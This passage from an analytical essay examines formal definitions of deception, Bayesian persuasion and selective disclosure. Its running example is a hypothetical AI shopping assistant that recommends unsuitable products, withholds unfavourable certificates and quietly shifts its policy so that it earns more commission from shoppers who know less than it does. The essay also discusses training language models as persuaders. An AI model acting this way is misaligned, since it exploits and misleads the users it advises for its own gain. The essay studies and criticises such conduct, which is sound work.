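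Their version excludes hallucinations and software errors, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that invents a glowing review and treats it as fact. It does cover true statements that mislead, which can be the main danger. Starace and colleagues found that 95.8% of a computer-controlled game character's deception relied on misdirection rather than fabrication, so checking its statements against the facts would have missed nearly all of it.

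### Combining losses and beliefs

Some researchers have tried to measure both kinds of harm at once. In the main example from Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), Sam is selling a house and can tell Luca about features such as the number of bedrooms before Luca decides whether to sign up for a viewing. Luca interprets what Sam says using a model of how Sam talks. That model may be wrong, so the framework covers credulous listeners as well as suspicious ones.

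The baseline is again the listener's prior beliefs. The measure can track changes in Luca's payoff, the accuracy of his beliefs, or a weighted combination of the two. The credulous shopper's payoff falls by 1 after a false recommendation, and the probability they give to the truth falls by 0.7. The payoff of the shopper who hears only about good ratings also falls by 1, but the probability they give to a bad match falls by 0.3. A lie about a local workshop doesn't lower the shopper's payoff if they would have bought the product anyway, but the belief part of the measure can still detect it.

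In the user study, a language model turned the speaker's moves into natural dialogue, and each person rated ten conversations from each situation. The combined measure matched the ratings best, but Abdulhai and colleagues chose its weights by regression, which gives it an advantage over either part alone. For the house sale, it also improved only slightly on the measure based on beliefs alone.

The researchers also had language models rate the conversations. GPT-4's ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.16 to 0.19), and two other models' ratings correlated even less. These models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would rate them.

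Abdulhai and colleagues leave open whether it is deception when a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that affect the decision. The true recommendation that leads a shopper to overestimate a product's ratings is one example. If the measure counted only errors that affect the decision, this recommendation would not count as deceptive, but neither would the lie about the workshop.

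### Can a lie deceive people who expect it?

If everyone knows when a sender uses a signal, it is hard to say what makes the signal false. Davis's online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times in five and to a tree the fifth time. A child might conclude that "dog" means a dog and that the speaker sometimes lies, or that it means "80% likely to be a dog." If the meaning of a signal is just how it should change a receiver's probabilities, the second reading seems to fit better, in which case the speaker isn't lying.

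Davis uses fireflies to illustrate the problem. A firefly entering a patch of forest has a 1/3 chance of finding a mate, a 1/6 chance of finding a predator and a 1/2 chance of finding nothing. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then predators start to imitate the flash. A firefly that hasn't adapted sees a predator's flash and becomes certain it has found a mate, and the predator eats it. This is deceptive if deception means benefiting from making a receiver's beliefs less accurate, which is close to the definition in *AI Deception*.

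Suppose the species then adapts, so that fireflies respond to a flash as if they knew that predators use it too. A flash now raises a firefly's estimate of the chance of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, and its estimate of the chance of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. When a predator is there, the second change is in the right direction, so by the same definition the flash is no longer deceptive. Davis quotes the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who agree that the predator's signal seems deceptive but argue that it isn't, because not all sneaky behavior is deception.

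Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett offer a way to keep a signal's ordinary meaning. As Davis explains it, they take that meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates and approaching fireflies both benefit if the flash reveals a mate, so the flash means "mate", and the predator's flash is false even when its targets expect some false flashes. Lies then depend on honest use of the same signal. If predators became so common that fireflies ignored all flashes, the flash would have no meaning left to exploit. The same is true of recommendations from the shopping assistant that recommends everything, because rational shoppers ignore them.

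The probability that the receiver assigns to the true state may also be the wrong measure. A reader's reply to Davis gives an example in which someone is looking for an object that could be north, south, east or west. The searcher knows that two-thirds of witnesses want to help and the rest want to mislead them by naming the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south." The probability the searcher assigns to north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. But the probability they assign to south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so they walk directly away from the object.

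Sobel's definition correctly counts "south" as deceptive even though it improves on the prior, because if the witness had said "north," the searcher would have put the chance of north at 2/3. The definition has more trouble with the fireflies. If mates and predators always flash, darkness means nothing is there, so the predator has no signal that would leave its target with a more accurate belief. The flash is then deceptive by Sobel's definition only if the predator could also send some recognizable warning.

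Comparing the receiver with a fully informed one gives a clearer answer. An informed firefly would stay away, so the firefly that approaches has positive regret and the predator has a positive gain from ignorance. Ward and colleagues' definition also applies, because the firefly acts as though it had observed a mate. The signal can harm the firefly even if the firefly calculated the odds correctly.

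### The Federal Trade Commission's three conditions

Regulators need a definition that they can apply without knowing every consumer's probabilities. The FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception sets three conditions. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct. A seller can meet these conditions without intending to deceive anyone. Sobel notes that damage captures all three, while deception as defined above leaves out materiality.

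The condition about reasonable consumers excludes much of the exaggeration that people expect. The FTC generally leaves puffery alone if ordinary consumers don't take it seriously, and doesn't hold a baker responsible for someone who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But it rejected the defense that "electronic miracle" was mere puffery for a television antenna, because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. If a seller targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would react, so the receiver's assumed credulity depends on the audience.

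Materiality depends on a counterfactual, since the FTC says that deception injures consumers if they would have chosen differently without it. This is close to positive regret, except that the comparison is with a consumer who wasn't deceived but may still know less than the seller. The standard therefore allows some omissions of information that would have helped. For example, an assistant that never comments on whether a product suits the user causes regret but probably doesn't violate the standard. It probably would if it praised the ratings of a product it knew to be unsuitable, because leaving out the unsuitability would make the praise misleading.

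The agency has begun to apply these ideas to AI. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a proposed policy statement in which the agency warns that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticizes this approach and compares it to the agency's 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers. Under the 1983 conditions, steering would be deceptive only if the altered answer were likely to mislead a reasonable user about something that affects their choice.

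### Where the definitions disagree

In the table below, "yes" means the message is deceptive under that definition or test. Sending a message takes no effort, except for the fire warning, which takes a little. Shoppers are credulous unless otherwise noted, and receivers would believe the whole truth if the sender told it. The homebuyer initially assumes the roof is sound, and the seller never comments on any roof. The fireflies have adapted to the predators and approach only if they see a flash. "Regret and gain" requires both to be positive, and policy disclosure is applied only to the immediate decision.

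| Case | Literal test | Regret and gain | Policy disclosure | Sobel | Expected surprise | Ward and colleagues | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends everything, and the product doesn't fit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant recommends everything, and the product fits | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Assistant mentions good ratings only when the product doesn't fit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | About fit, yes; about the full state, no | Yes | Yes |
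| One of 20 bad recommendations among 50, to a shopper who knows the policy | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie about a local workshop, and the shopper would buy anyway | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | On beliefs, yes; on payoff, no |
| Assistant never comments, and the product fits | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seller never comments, and the roof leaks | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
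| Predator imitates a mate's flash | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | On payoff, yes; on beliefs, no |
| True fire warning | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

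## Bayesian persuasion: profiting from ignorance without lying

The assistant that recommends 30 good products and 20 bad ones in every 100 sells all 50, even to shoppers who know its policy. It could sell more by recommending more of the bad ones. Each recommendation would then be less reliable, but shoppers would keep buying as long as at least half of the recommended products were good. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how much a sender can gain this way when the receiver is rational and knows that the sender chose the information to influence them.

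### The prosecutor and the judge

In the main example of Bayesian persuasion, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, and the prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and must by law report the full result.

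Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

The shopping example has the same structure. The company first chooses a sending policy that it can't change later, and the shopper learns the policy. The assistant then finds out whether a product fits and sends the message the policy prescribes. The shopper updates by Bayes' rule and decides whether to buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.

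Suppose the assistant recommends every good product and recommends a bad one with probability q. Then

P(fits | recommended) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q)

This is at least one half when q is at most 3/7. If q equals 3/7, the assistant recommends 30 good products and 30 bad ones, and the shopper buys all 60.

| Policy | Bought per 100 | Share of purchases that fit | Correct decisions per 100 | Shopper's average payoff | Assistant's average payoff |
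|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | n/a | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 100% | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All good products and 20 bad ones | 50 | 60% | 80 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All good products and 30 bad ones | 60 | 50% | 70 | 0 | 0.6 |

With 30 bad recommendations, the shopper decides correctly 70% of the time, the same as with no advice. The shopper now buys the 30 good products they would have missed without advice, but also buys 30 bad ones. The advice contains information, since any product the assistant doesn't recommend is certain not to fit, but the assistant gets all of the benefit.

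Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result for a firm that decides how much a free trial or test drive will reveal. The firm does best with a trial that leaves some consumers sure that the product isn't for them and the rest just keen enough to buy. They suggest that a car salesman might tell some kinds of buyers not to buy a given car, because this makes the salesman more credible to everyone else. In our example, the assistant's silence about 40 bad products makes its recommendation of the other 30 bad ones believable.

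The assumption about indifferent receivers matters little. If the assistant recommended 29 bad products instead of 30, the shopper would strictly prefer to buy, and the assistant would lose only one sale per 100 products.

### Beliefs that average to the prior

As in Christiano's model, a rational shopper's beliefs average to the prior. With 30 bad recommendations, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of beliefs that averages to the prior "Bayes plausible."

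No policy can sell such a shopper more than 60 products in 100. The shopper buys only when their belief is at least 0.5, so if they buy a fraction b of all products, their average belief across all products is at least 0.5b. That average has to be 0.3, so b can't be more than 0.6.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that some policy will produce any Bayes-plausible set of beliefs. We can find the policy by rearranging Bayes' rule:

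P(message | state) = P(state | message) × P(message) ÷ P(state)

Suppose we want the assistant to recommend the product 60% of the time, and each recommendation to leave the shopper believing there is a 0.5 probability that the product is good. The assistant must then recommend a good product with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1, and a bad one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7.

The sender can therefore choose the receiver's possible beliefs first, provided only that they average to the prior, and work out the messages afterwards. The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages both lead the shopper to buy, the assistant can replace them with a single recommendation to buy, and the shopper will still want to follow it.

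### The sender's payoff as a function of belief

Let p be the shopper's belief that the product fits, and let v(p) be the assistant's payoff at that belief. In this example, v(p) is 0 when p is below one half and 1 otherwise, so its graph is a single step.

A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph rises in a straight line from height 0 at p = 0 to height 1 at p = 0.5, where it meets the corner of the step, and then runs flat to p = 1. The string traces V, the concave closure of v, which is the smallest concave function that never falls below v. Here V(p) = 2p for p up to 0.5, and V(p) = 1 beyond that.

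The sender's highest possible average payoff is the height of the string directly above the prior. Suppose a policy produces the belief x with probability t and the belief y otherwise. The sender's average payoff is then t × v(x) + (1 − t) × v(y), which is the height above the prior of the straight line joining the graph's points at x and y. The sender can use any pair of beliefs that averages to the prior, so it picks the pair whose line is highest there. At a prior of 0.3, the string has a height of 0.6, and its sloping section runs from 0 to 0.5, the two beliefs that the best policy produces.

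Full disclosure instead produces beliefs of 0 and 1. The line between the points on the graph at those beliefs is only 0.3 high at the prior.

Two features of the best policy hold much more generally. First, a shopper who walks away is certain that the product doesn't fit. If the assistant ever stayed silent about a good product, it could recommend that product instead, which would add a sale and make its recommendations more credible. Second, a shopper who buys is only just willing to. If they were any more willing, the assistant could recommend bad products slightly more often and shoppers would still buy.

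### When persuasion pays

A sender benefits from persuasion if V is higher than v at the prior, because some policy then earns more than saying nothing. If v is concave everywhere, the sender never benefits and does best to stay silent. If v is convex and not also concave, the sender benefits whenever the receiver isn't already certain, and full disclosure is a best policy.

The step-shaped v is neither concave nor convex, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that in such cases the sender benefits from persuasion if there is something the sender would want the receiver to know and the receiver isn't on the verge of changing their mind. Both conditions hold here. The assistant would like shoppers to know when a product fits, and a shopper at 0.3 is well short of buying, so slightly worse news doesn't lose the assistant a sale.

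If 60 products in 100 fit, an uninformed shopper buys everything, so the assistant says nothing and makes 100 sales, 40 of them mistakes. Kamenica and Gentzkow measure the gain from persuasion against silence, so here the gain is zero. But the assistant still profits from the shopper's ignorance, since an informed shopper would have bought only 60.

In another of their examples, a lobbying group pays for a study to influence a politician, who will choose whatever policy seems best for society given the evidence. The group's ideal policy puts weight α on what is best for society and weight 1 − α on a fixed, extreme policy. Apart from a constant, the group's payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's estimate of the best policy. A more informative study spreads these estimates out, which raises their average square. The group should therefore pay for a fully revealing study if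 α is above one half and for no study if it is below. This choice does not depend on how extreme the fixed policy is.

In this model, a slanted study is never the group's uniquely best choice, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational, the lobbyists cannot commit to reporting honestly, or real payoffs differ from those in the example.

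Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender may reveal less as its interests come closer to the receiver's. Suppose the store introduces partial refunds, so that a bad purchase costs the shopper only 0.5. This brings the shopper's interests closer to the assistant's, because the shopper is now willing to buy when the probability that a product is good is only 1/3. The assistant can recommend 60 bad products along with the 30 good ones and sell all 90. The shopper's average payoff is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, the same as before the refunds, so the assistant captures the whole benefit of refunds meant to protect the shopper.

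### What makes the commitment credible

All of this depends on the assistant keeping to its policy. Once it knows that a product is bad, it would always rather recommend it, and shoppers who expected it to give in would stop buying. The assistant therefore needs some way to bind itself. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this is a strong assumption, but they list several settings where it is reasonable:

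- The law may require disclosure. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused.
- An institution may adopt a fixed rule for summarizing what it knows. A school can choose a coarse grading scale, and a rating agency can choose how it scores hospitals.
- Researchers may have to register a study in advance, as they do for drug trials.
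- The receiver may watch the test happen, as with a public taste test or a trial version of a program.

The same upper limit applies to a sender that can't commit, because a sender gains at least as much with commitment as with any other form of communication with the same rational receiver. Without commitment, its payoff may be lower. For example, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that the sender can fall short of the limit if the receiver suspects it of running further experiments in private.

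The shopping company could commit to a public compatibility quiz. Suppose every good product passes, but so do three in seven bad ones, and the assistant reports only whether a product passed. Shoppers who know how lenient the quiz is will buy the 60 products that pass. The company makes as many sales as before, and every statement the assistant makes is true.

If the assistant instead says "this suits you" about the same 60 products, 30 of its statements are lies. But shoppers who know the policy take the words to mean an even chance of a good fit, and they act as they would after the quiz. Banning false statements would change the assistant's wording but wouldn't reduce its sales.

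### What the tests say

The tests treat this policy like the one with 20 bad recommendations. All 60 recommendations pass the policy-disclosure test, and also the literal test if messages are free. But regret and gain from ignorance are both 1 for each of the 30 bad recommendations, so half of the recommendations are now exploitative.

The average gain from ignorance is easy to calculate for any policy. It is the average, over all states and all the messages that the policy sends in them, of the gain defined earlier:

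average gain = E[u_S(a(m), θ) − u_S(a*(θ), θ)]

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

average gain = E[u_S(a(m), θ)] − E[u_S(a*(θ), θ)]

The first term is what the sender earns, leaving out any cost of the messages themselves. The second depends only on the state and is what the sender would earn if the receiver always knew the state, which Dai and colleagues call the sender's full-disclosure payoff. The average gain from ignorance is therefore the sender's payoff minus its full-disclosure payoff.

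For the shopping assistant, this is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which matches the 30 products in every 100 on which it gains 1. On the graph, this difference is the distance at the prior between the string and the full-disclosure line. By the same proof, the shopper's average regret is their full-information payoff minus their actual payoff, or 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

The identity also holds for credulous receivers, because the proof doesn't depend on how the receiver forms beliefs. A sender using its best committed policy never has a negative average gain, since it could have chosen full disclosure instead. The average gain is zero only if full disclosure is one of the sender's best policies, which a designer could try to arrange by changing the sender's rewards.

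An average gain of zero doesn't rule out deception, however. Suppose the assistant recommends 15 of the good products and 15 bad ones. The shopper buys all 30, so half of the purchases are mistakes. The assistant earns 0.3, the same as under full disclosure, so its average gain from ignorance is zero. But it gains 1 on each of the 15 bad products it sells and loses 1 on each of the 15 good ones it doesn't recommend. These cancel in the average, so we have to look at gains and losses separately to detect the deception.

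### Zero regret doesn't mean saying everything

A stricter rule would require zero regret in every state, as Koessler and Skreta's safe policies do. If the receiver has a single best action in each state, they take the same actions under this rule as under full disclosure.

To prove this, take any message m that the policy sometimes sends in state θ. Zero regret means that

u_R(a(m), θ) = u_R(a*(θ), θ)

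so the receiver's actual action is as good for them as their best one. Since only one action is best in that state, a(m) must be a*(θ). Conversely, if the receiver always takes a*(θ), regret is zero by definition.

The sender's gain from ignorance is then also zero for every message, because the receiver does what an informed receiver would do. The assistant would have to give up the 30 bad recommendations, so sales would fall from 60 to 30 in every 100 and the shopper's average payoff would rise from 0 to 0.3. In this example, the rule only transfers money, because each bad sale gives the assistant 1 and costs the shopper 1. Their combined payoff is 0.6 either way.

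The assistant still doesn't have to say everything it knows. For example, it can recommend a product that fits without mentioning the ratings, since they wouldn't change the shopper's decision. The only restriction is that it must not send the same message in states where the receiver's best actions differ. If one action is best in every state that a rational receiver considers possible after a message, it is best whatever probabilities the receiver assigns to those states.

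How much the assistant can leave out depends on the choice. To help someone pick the best of 40 laptops, it only has to name the best one, not how the other 39 compare. If the best one might be out of stock, the shopper also needs to know which is second best. If the assistant gives the same message to many shoppers with different needs, it has to distinguish between states whenever at least one shopper would act differently in them.

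The condition that each state has a single best action matters because, if two kettles are equally good for the shopper, the assistant can recommend the one with the higher commission without causing any regret. A travel chatbot can similarly steer travelers who are nearly indifferent. Zero regret protects the shopper from bad choices, but the commission can still influence the assistant's advice.

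### Is it deception?

Philosophers don't agree on what "deception" and "manipulation" mean. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who debate the ethics of either therefore risk talking past each other. Writers on Bayesian persuasion also differ on what counts as deception. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, say that language models can influence people by strategically revealing information "without resorting to deception." But *Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures* (2019), an engineering paper, describes one use of the same framework as deception, even though the receiver knows how the sender constructs the signal.

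The case against calling it deception is that the shopper makes no mistake. They think a recommended product has an even chance of fitting, and half of the recommended products do fit. They know about the commission and the policy, and could ignore the assistant. On average, they do no worse by listening. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, this suggests they aren't fully rational.

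*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) builds this view into its definition of deception. A sender deceives if it departs from the policy the receiver expects and so gives the receiver a different belief than the policy would have produced. Eilat and Neeman argue that we can only judge deception against what the receiver expects, since a speaker can't deceive someone who doesn't believe them. By this definition, the assistant's bad recommendations aren't deceptive, because the policy calls for them, but recommending a 31st bad product would be.

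But a sender that never deceives in this sense isn't necessarily good for the receiver. In one of Eilat and Neeman's examples, the state is good with probability 1/3, and the sender always wants the receiver to act as though it were good. The receiver loses 1 for each wrong action. Eilat and Neeman model the sender's aversion to deceiving as a penalty that grows with the distance between the belief the sender creates and the belief it should have created.

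| Cost of deceiving | What the sender does | Sender's average payoff | How often the receiver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends messages that the receiver ignores | 0 | 1/3 |
| Equal to the change in belief | Can credibly reveal the state | 1/3 | Never |
| Unlimited | Keeps to the best policy for persuasion | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The receiver does best with a moderately scrupulous sender. A sender that would never depart from its policy can choose one that leaves the receiver no better off than hearing nothing would. Eilat and Neeman prove more generally that raising the penalty for deceiving, in the sense of departing from the policy, never hurts the sender in its best equilibrium, so being unable to deceive can be a commercial advantage. A higher penalty can help or hurt the receiver.

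Sobel's definition supports the opposite view because it counts a bad recommendation as deceptive even when the shopper knows the policy. Sobel says of a similar case that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average," but the sender still causes some bad decisions.

We can also identify those decisions. In each of the 30 cases, the assistant knows when it recommends the product that it doesn't fit the shopper, and its records would list them all. A shopper who later read those records could fairly complain about their own purchase, and the company's disclosure that it does this to half of its buyers wouldn't be much of an answer.

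A roulette player also knows the odds and loses some bets, but the casino doesn't know which number will come up when it takes the bet. If it did know, and steered players toward losing numbers, publishing how often it did so wouldn't make the game honest. Poker players face opponents who know something they don't, but they have chosen a game in which bluffing is part of the fun, while someone asking a shopping assistant for advice would prefer to be told the answer.

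The defense therefore holds for the policy as a whole but not for each recommendation. The shopper's beliefs are right on average over 60 products, but each bad recommendation depends on the shopper not knowing something the assistant knows. A standard meant to protect the person receiving the advice should count those 30 recommendations against the assistant, whether or not we call them deception.

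The quiz is a harder case if the company never finds out which products fit and sees only the quiz results, which the assistant reports in full. A receiver with all the company's information would know only that a product had passed, and would still buy it. Regret and gain from ignorance are then both zero, yet the company sells the same 30 bad products as before. It has avoided the test by choosing not to learn which products fit. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is in the same position, since the example doesn't require the prosecutor to know who is guilty.

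They suggest defining the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run, and treating a less informative test as a choice to blur that result. If the company could easily have written a better quiz, we can then compare the shopper's choice with the one they would have made after taking it, and the 30 bad sales again count as exploitative. If no better quiz is feasible, the even odds reflect the limits of what anyone could find out, and the company has withheld nothing. An evaluator would therefore have to ask why the sender doesn't know more.

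### When the receiver is credulous or doesn't know the policy

The limit of 60 sales exists only because shoppers don't fully trust the assistant's recommendations. If shoppers are credulous, the assistant can recommend all 100 products and sell every one. By the identity above, its average gain from ignorance rises to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the shopper loses 0.4 on average. This policy fails the policy-disclosure test. Requiring the assistant to pass the test would limit it to 60 sales per 100 products, even with credulous shoppers.

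A shopper can also understand the policy perfectly but be wrong about the prior. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) studies receivers who misunderstand how two aspects of a decision are connected. Receivers who overestimate how often they and the sender want the same thing are easier to persuade, so the sender can send the "wrong" message more often. Underestimating it helps the receivers and hurts the sender.

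The table applies this to the shopping example, where the assistant and the shopper want the same thing only if the product fits. In every row, 30 out of 100 products fit, and the assistant recommends all 30 along with as many bad ones as the shopper will tolerate.

| Shopper | Bad products recommended per 100 | Sales per 100 | Shopper's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the policy and the true prior | 30 | 60 | 0 |
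| Knows the policy but thinks 3 in 8 products fit | 42 | 72 | −0.12 |
| Knows the policy but thinks 1 in 8 products fit | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Takes every recommendation at face value | 70 | 100 | −0.4 |

The pessimist does better than the shopper who is right about everything, because the assistant has to be more honest to sell them anything.

Most real audiences are mixed. Suppose the assistant must use the same policy for everyone, and a fraction c of shoppers are credulous while the rest know the policy and the true prior. With 30 bad recommendations, it sells 60 products in 100 to each group. If it recommends everything, it sells all 100 to the credulous shoppers and none to the others, for an average of 100c. It therefore recommends everything if more than 60% of shoppers are credulous. Below that level, the informed shoppers partly protect the credulous ones. That protection would disappear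 if the assistant could tell the groups apart and treat them differently.

Many people who use an assistant will never learn its policy. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that a receiver can't choose the best response to a message without knowing how the sender chooses its messages, which is why the theory needs commitment. A shopper might learn the policy from experience, by noticing that half of what they buy doesn't fit. But the company could change the policy without telling them. If a shopper is used to 20 bad recommendations among 50 and the assistant moves to 30 among 60, the shopper will still think each recommended product has a 0.6 chance of fitting, when the true chance is 0.5. This is deception even by Eilat and Neeman's definition, because the assistant has departed from the policy the shopper expects.

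Cheng and You's experiments leave out the same information. Cheng and You use Bayesian persuasion to train language models as persuaders on topics from online debates, with other language models as receivers. The persuader has access to the true state and earns a reward when the receiver's final choice is better for the persuader than the best outcome the persuader could have expected under the prior. This training made even a small model with 3 billion parameters much more persuasive, and its skill carried over to other receiver models.

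The receiver is given the message, the prior, its own payoffs and its available actions, but not the persuader's policy. That policy changes throughout training while the receiver stays fixed, so the receiver can't learn how the persuader has started to select its messages. Cheng and You had 45 people review transcripts, and the results suggested that the receiver changed its beliefs in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But a change can look reasonable to someone reading the message and still be too large for someone who knew how the persuader chose it. The claim that such models persuade without deception is well supported in the theory, where the receiver knows the policy, but much less so in an experiment where the receiver doesn't.

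## Selective disclosure when the sender cannot commit

Bayesian persuasion requires the adviser to commit to a policy in advance, which few advisers can do. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi et al., 2026) points out that a language model usually gives advice after seeing the relevant information and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders could verify. The same is true of most human advisers. An adviser who can't commit can still choose which facts to mention, and the listener has to guess why the adviser left out the others.

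### Why silence can reveal bad news

In the disclosure game described earlier, the sender can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that such a sender may end up revealing everything, even if it would rather not.

Suppose the shopping assistant sells refurbished laptops and earns a share of the price. A laboratory has given each laptop a certificate with a grade of A, B or C, and the three grades are equally common. A grade A laptop is worth $300 to the shopper, a B $200 and a C $100. The shopper pays whatever they expect the laptop to be worth.

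If shoppers learned nothing from silence, they would pay the average of $200 for a laptop without a visible certificate. An assistant with a grade A laptop would therefore show the certificate and get $300. The laptops without a visible certificate would then all be B or C, worth $150 on average, so an assistant with a B would do better to show its certificate too. Only the C laptops would be left, and shoppers would pay $100 for them. Economists call this unravelling.

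Vague claims don't help the assistant either. If it proves only that a laptop is "grade B or better," the shopper assumes the grade is B, because the assistant would have disclosed an A.

The assistant with a grade C laptop has withheld the certificate, but the shopper knows the grade anyway. Sobel shows that a sender deceives nobody in an equilibrium where each state leads to a different message, since the receiver always ends up with accurate beliefs. Here silence is one of those messages, and it misleads no one as long as shoppers know that the assistant has a certificate and correctly infer why the assistant hasn't shown it.

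### When the sender may have no evidence

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop if the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence. Alempaki, Burdea and Read explain in *Deceptive Communication* (2021) that firms with bad news can stay silent because consumers can't distinguish them from firms with no news.

Suppose the laboratory never tested half of the laptops. Out of every 60, there are 30 with no certificate and 10 of each grade. The untested laptops are worth $200 on average, but nobody knows which are the good ones. The assistant shows every A and B certificate and says nothing about the rest, which leaves the shopper with 30 untested laptops and 10 grade C ones that all look the same. Their average value is

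(30 × $200 + 10 × $100) ÷ 40 = $175

The assistant can therefore sell a grade C laptop for $175 by keeping quiet. It still shows the B certificates, because a laptop with one sells for $200. The more laptops the laboratory missed, the more the assistant gains from hiding a C certificate.

| Laptops without a certificate | Price after silence | Overpayment for a grade C laptop |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $0 |
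| 10% | $125 | $25 |
| 50% | $175 | $75 |
| 90% | $196 | $96 |

When half the laptops are untested, shoppers overpay by $75 on each of the 10 C laptops and underpay by $25 on each of the 30 untested ones. Both amounts total $750, so shoppers as a group lose nothing. The assistant gains $750 on the C laptops but loses the same amount on the untested ones, because shoppers don't know it has nothing to hide about them. If different companies sell the two kinds, the honest company selling untested laptops loses $750 because the other withholds its test results.

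By Sobel's definition, silence about a C is now deceptive, because the certificate would have given the shopper an accurate belief. Silence about an untested laptop isn't, because the assistant can't prove that no certificate exists. Sobel notes that partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium when the receiver isn't sure the sender is informed. The shopper may know all this and correctly put the chance of a C at one in four, but still can't tell whether this laptop got a C or was never tested.

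### When receivers are not skeptical enough

Unravelling can also fail when everyone knows that the sender has evidence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders had left out, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. Home buyers get little such feedback, since they may buy a house only two or three times in their life.

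We can add such receivers to the laptop example. Suppose every laptop has a certificate, but 40% of shoppers infer nothing from silence and pay $200. The others infer that the laptop is grade C and pay $100. If the assistant says nothing about a grade C laptop, it gets $140 on average instead of $100, so it hides the certificate. It still shows B certificates, because everyone then pays $200.

The trusting shoppers overpay by $100 for each C they buy, and this time no shopper underpays, so shoppers lose as a group. Explaining to them what silence means would be enough to fix this. It would not be enough when some laptops are untested, because even a shopper who understands silence can't tell a hidden C from an untested laptop.

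### Lies, partial truths and silence in an experiment

Alempaki and colleagues compared silence with other ways of hiding the truth in three experiments with 3,615 people. A spin selects one of 20 segments on a wheel, 11 red and 9 blue. The sender can see the color if the segment is one of 14 visible ones (6 red and 8 blue) but not if it is one of the other 6 (5 red and 1 blue), so the sender might have nothing to disclose, as in Dye's account. The receiver gets a message and guesses the color, earning £2 for a correct guess and £1 for a wrong one. The sender earns £2 if the guess is red and £1 if it is blue.

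Only senders who saw blue had a reason to mislead, so only they chose a message. The researchers divided them into four groups, and each sender could tell the truth or send their group's one deceptive message. The computer automatically sent that same message in some cases where the message was innocent, so receivers couldn't be sure what it meant. The last two columns of the table compare the other groups with the group that could lie directly, after adjusting for participants' beliefs and backgrounds.

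| Deceptive message | When it was innocent | Senders who deceived | Receivers who guessed red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The segment is RED" | Sender saw red | Baseline | Baseline |
| "I don't know the colour of the segment" | Segment was hidden | 4 points higher, not significant | 23 points lower |
| "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE" | Segment was hidden | 13 points higher | 13 points lower |
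| Silence | Segment was hidden | 12.5 points higher | 25 points lower |

Overall, about half of the senders deceived. Senders were more willing to deceive with silence or a partial truth than with a direct lie, even though they expected silence to be less persuasive. Some people evidently give up money to avoid saying something false, but are less reluctant to let someone believe it.

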